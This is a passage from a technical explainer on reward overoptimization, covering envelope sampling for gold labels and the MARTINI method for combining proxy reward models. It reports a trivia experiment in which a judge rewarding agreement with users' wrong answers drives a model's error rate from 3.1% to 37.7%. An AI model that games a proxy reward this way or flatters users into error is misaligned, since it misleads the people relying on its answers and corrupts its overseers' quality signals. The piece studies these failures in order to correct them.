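A second experiment tested only the choice of which answers to label. A model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer, and a judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was initially wrong 3.1% of the time. The researchers calculated the tilted policy exactly, replacing the judge's score with the truth for every labelled answer. At λ = 4, the uncorrected judge raised the error rate to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% with 256 labels drawn from the base model, but fell to 2.1% with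 256 labels drawn from the envelope. Because the base model rarely gave wrong answers, labelling all 116 possible answers took more than 14,000 draws from it, compared with 450 from the envelope.

Of the remedies considered so far, envelope sampling has been tested most directly against misspecification, because the judge in both experiments had a systematic error that more of its own scores would not have corrected. Correcting the proxy gives the policy a new curve and requires only a few gold scores, but they must be for well-chosen answers. The main doubt is whether the proxy is close to the gold reward, as assumed, which a developer typically can't verify.

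The corrected reward must also be able to fit the labels. The trivia experiment guaranteed this by overwriting individual scores. If a developer instead refitted a Bradley–Terry model that couldn't match the judges' choices, the new fit would still be a compromise. Drawing comparisons from the envelope would give more weight in that compromise to the pairs that matter under heavy optimization.

### Learning what a score is worth

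The last approach keeps the existing proxies and learns from gold scores how to combine them. One version is MARTINI, from *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026). Several proxy reward models score a small set of outputs that also have gold scores or gold rankings. MARTINI fits a function from the proxy scores to the gold ones and uses it as the reward.

With unlimited gold scores, the fitted function gives the average gold reward of outputs with a given combination of proxy scores. Its mean squared error can't fall below the variance in gold reward that the proxy scores leave unexplained. At low λ, the KL divergence between the ideal tilted policy and the policy tilted by the learned reward is about λ²/2 times that error. If all the proxy scores miss the same information, no combination of them can recover it, and the only remedy is to add a score that contains it.

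With only one proxy, the ideal function is h(r), the average gold reward at each proxy reward. Overoptimization requires h to fall somewhere. If a developer tilts the base policy by h(r) instead of r, the covariance formula gives the rate at which gold reward changes with λ as

Cov_λ( g, h(r) ) = Var_λ( h(r) ),

which is never negative. Gold reward would then never fall, even though the proxy itself was no better than before. A tolerance or a ceiling can only make high scores equal, whereas h can also lower the reward for scores that are suspiciously high. Sargood and colleagues allow for this by letting the learned reward fall as a proxy's score rises.

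One test of MARTINI used a small text generator, four proxy scores, and either 256 gold scores or 256 gold rankings of eight texts each. The gold reward measured how predictable the text was to another language model. Steering the generator harder with only the best single proxy left its distribution of gold rewards further from the target than no steering did. Harder steering with MARTINI brought that distribution closer to the target, although the texts eventually drifted away from the target in other ways. In a test on images, with 32 gold scores for each prompt, MARTINI's average gold reward missed its target by 1.27 points, compared with 1.98 for the best alternative and 7.51 without steering. Both gold rewards were automated, so the tests show that MARTINI can partly correct imperfect proxies, but not how well it would work with human judgments.

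The labelled outputs in these tests came from the model before any steering, so they mostly show the gold reward at ordinary scores. If average gold reward starts to fall only above a score that one answer in 4,000 exceeds, a random set of 256 answers has only about a 6% chance of including one above that score. Without such answers, the learned reward would have to extrapolate h to the scores that heavy optimization favors. Labelling answers from the envelope could supply the missing data if the policy that generated the envelope had been optimized far enough to produce such answers.
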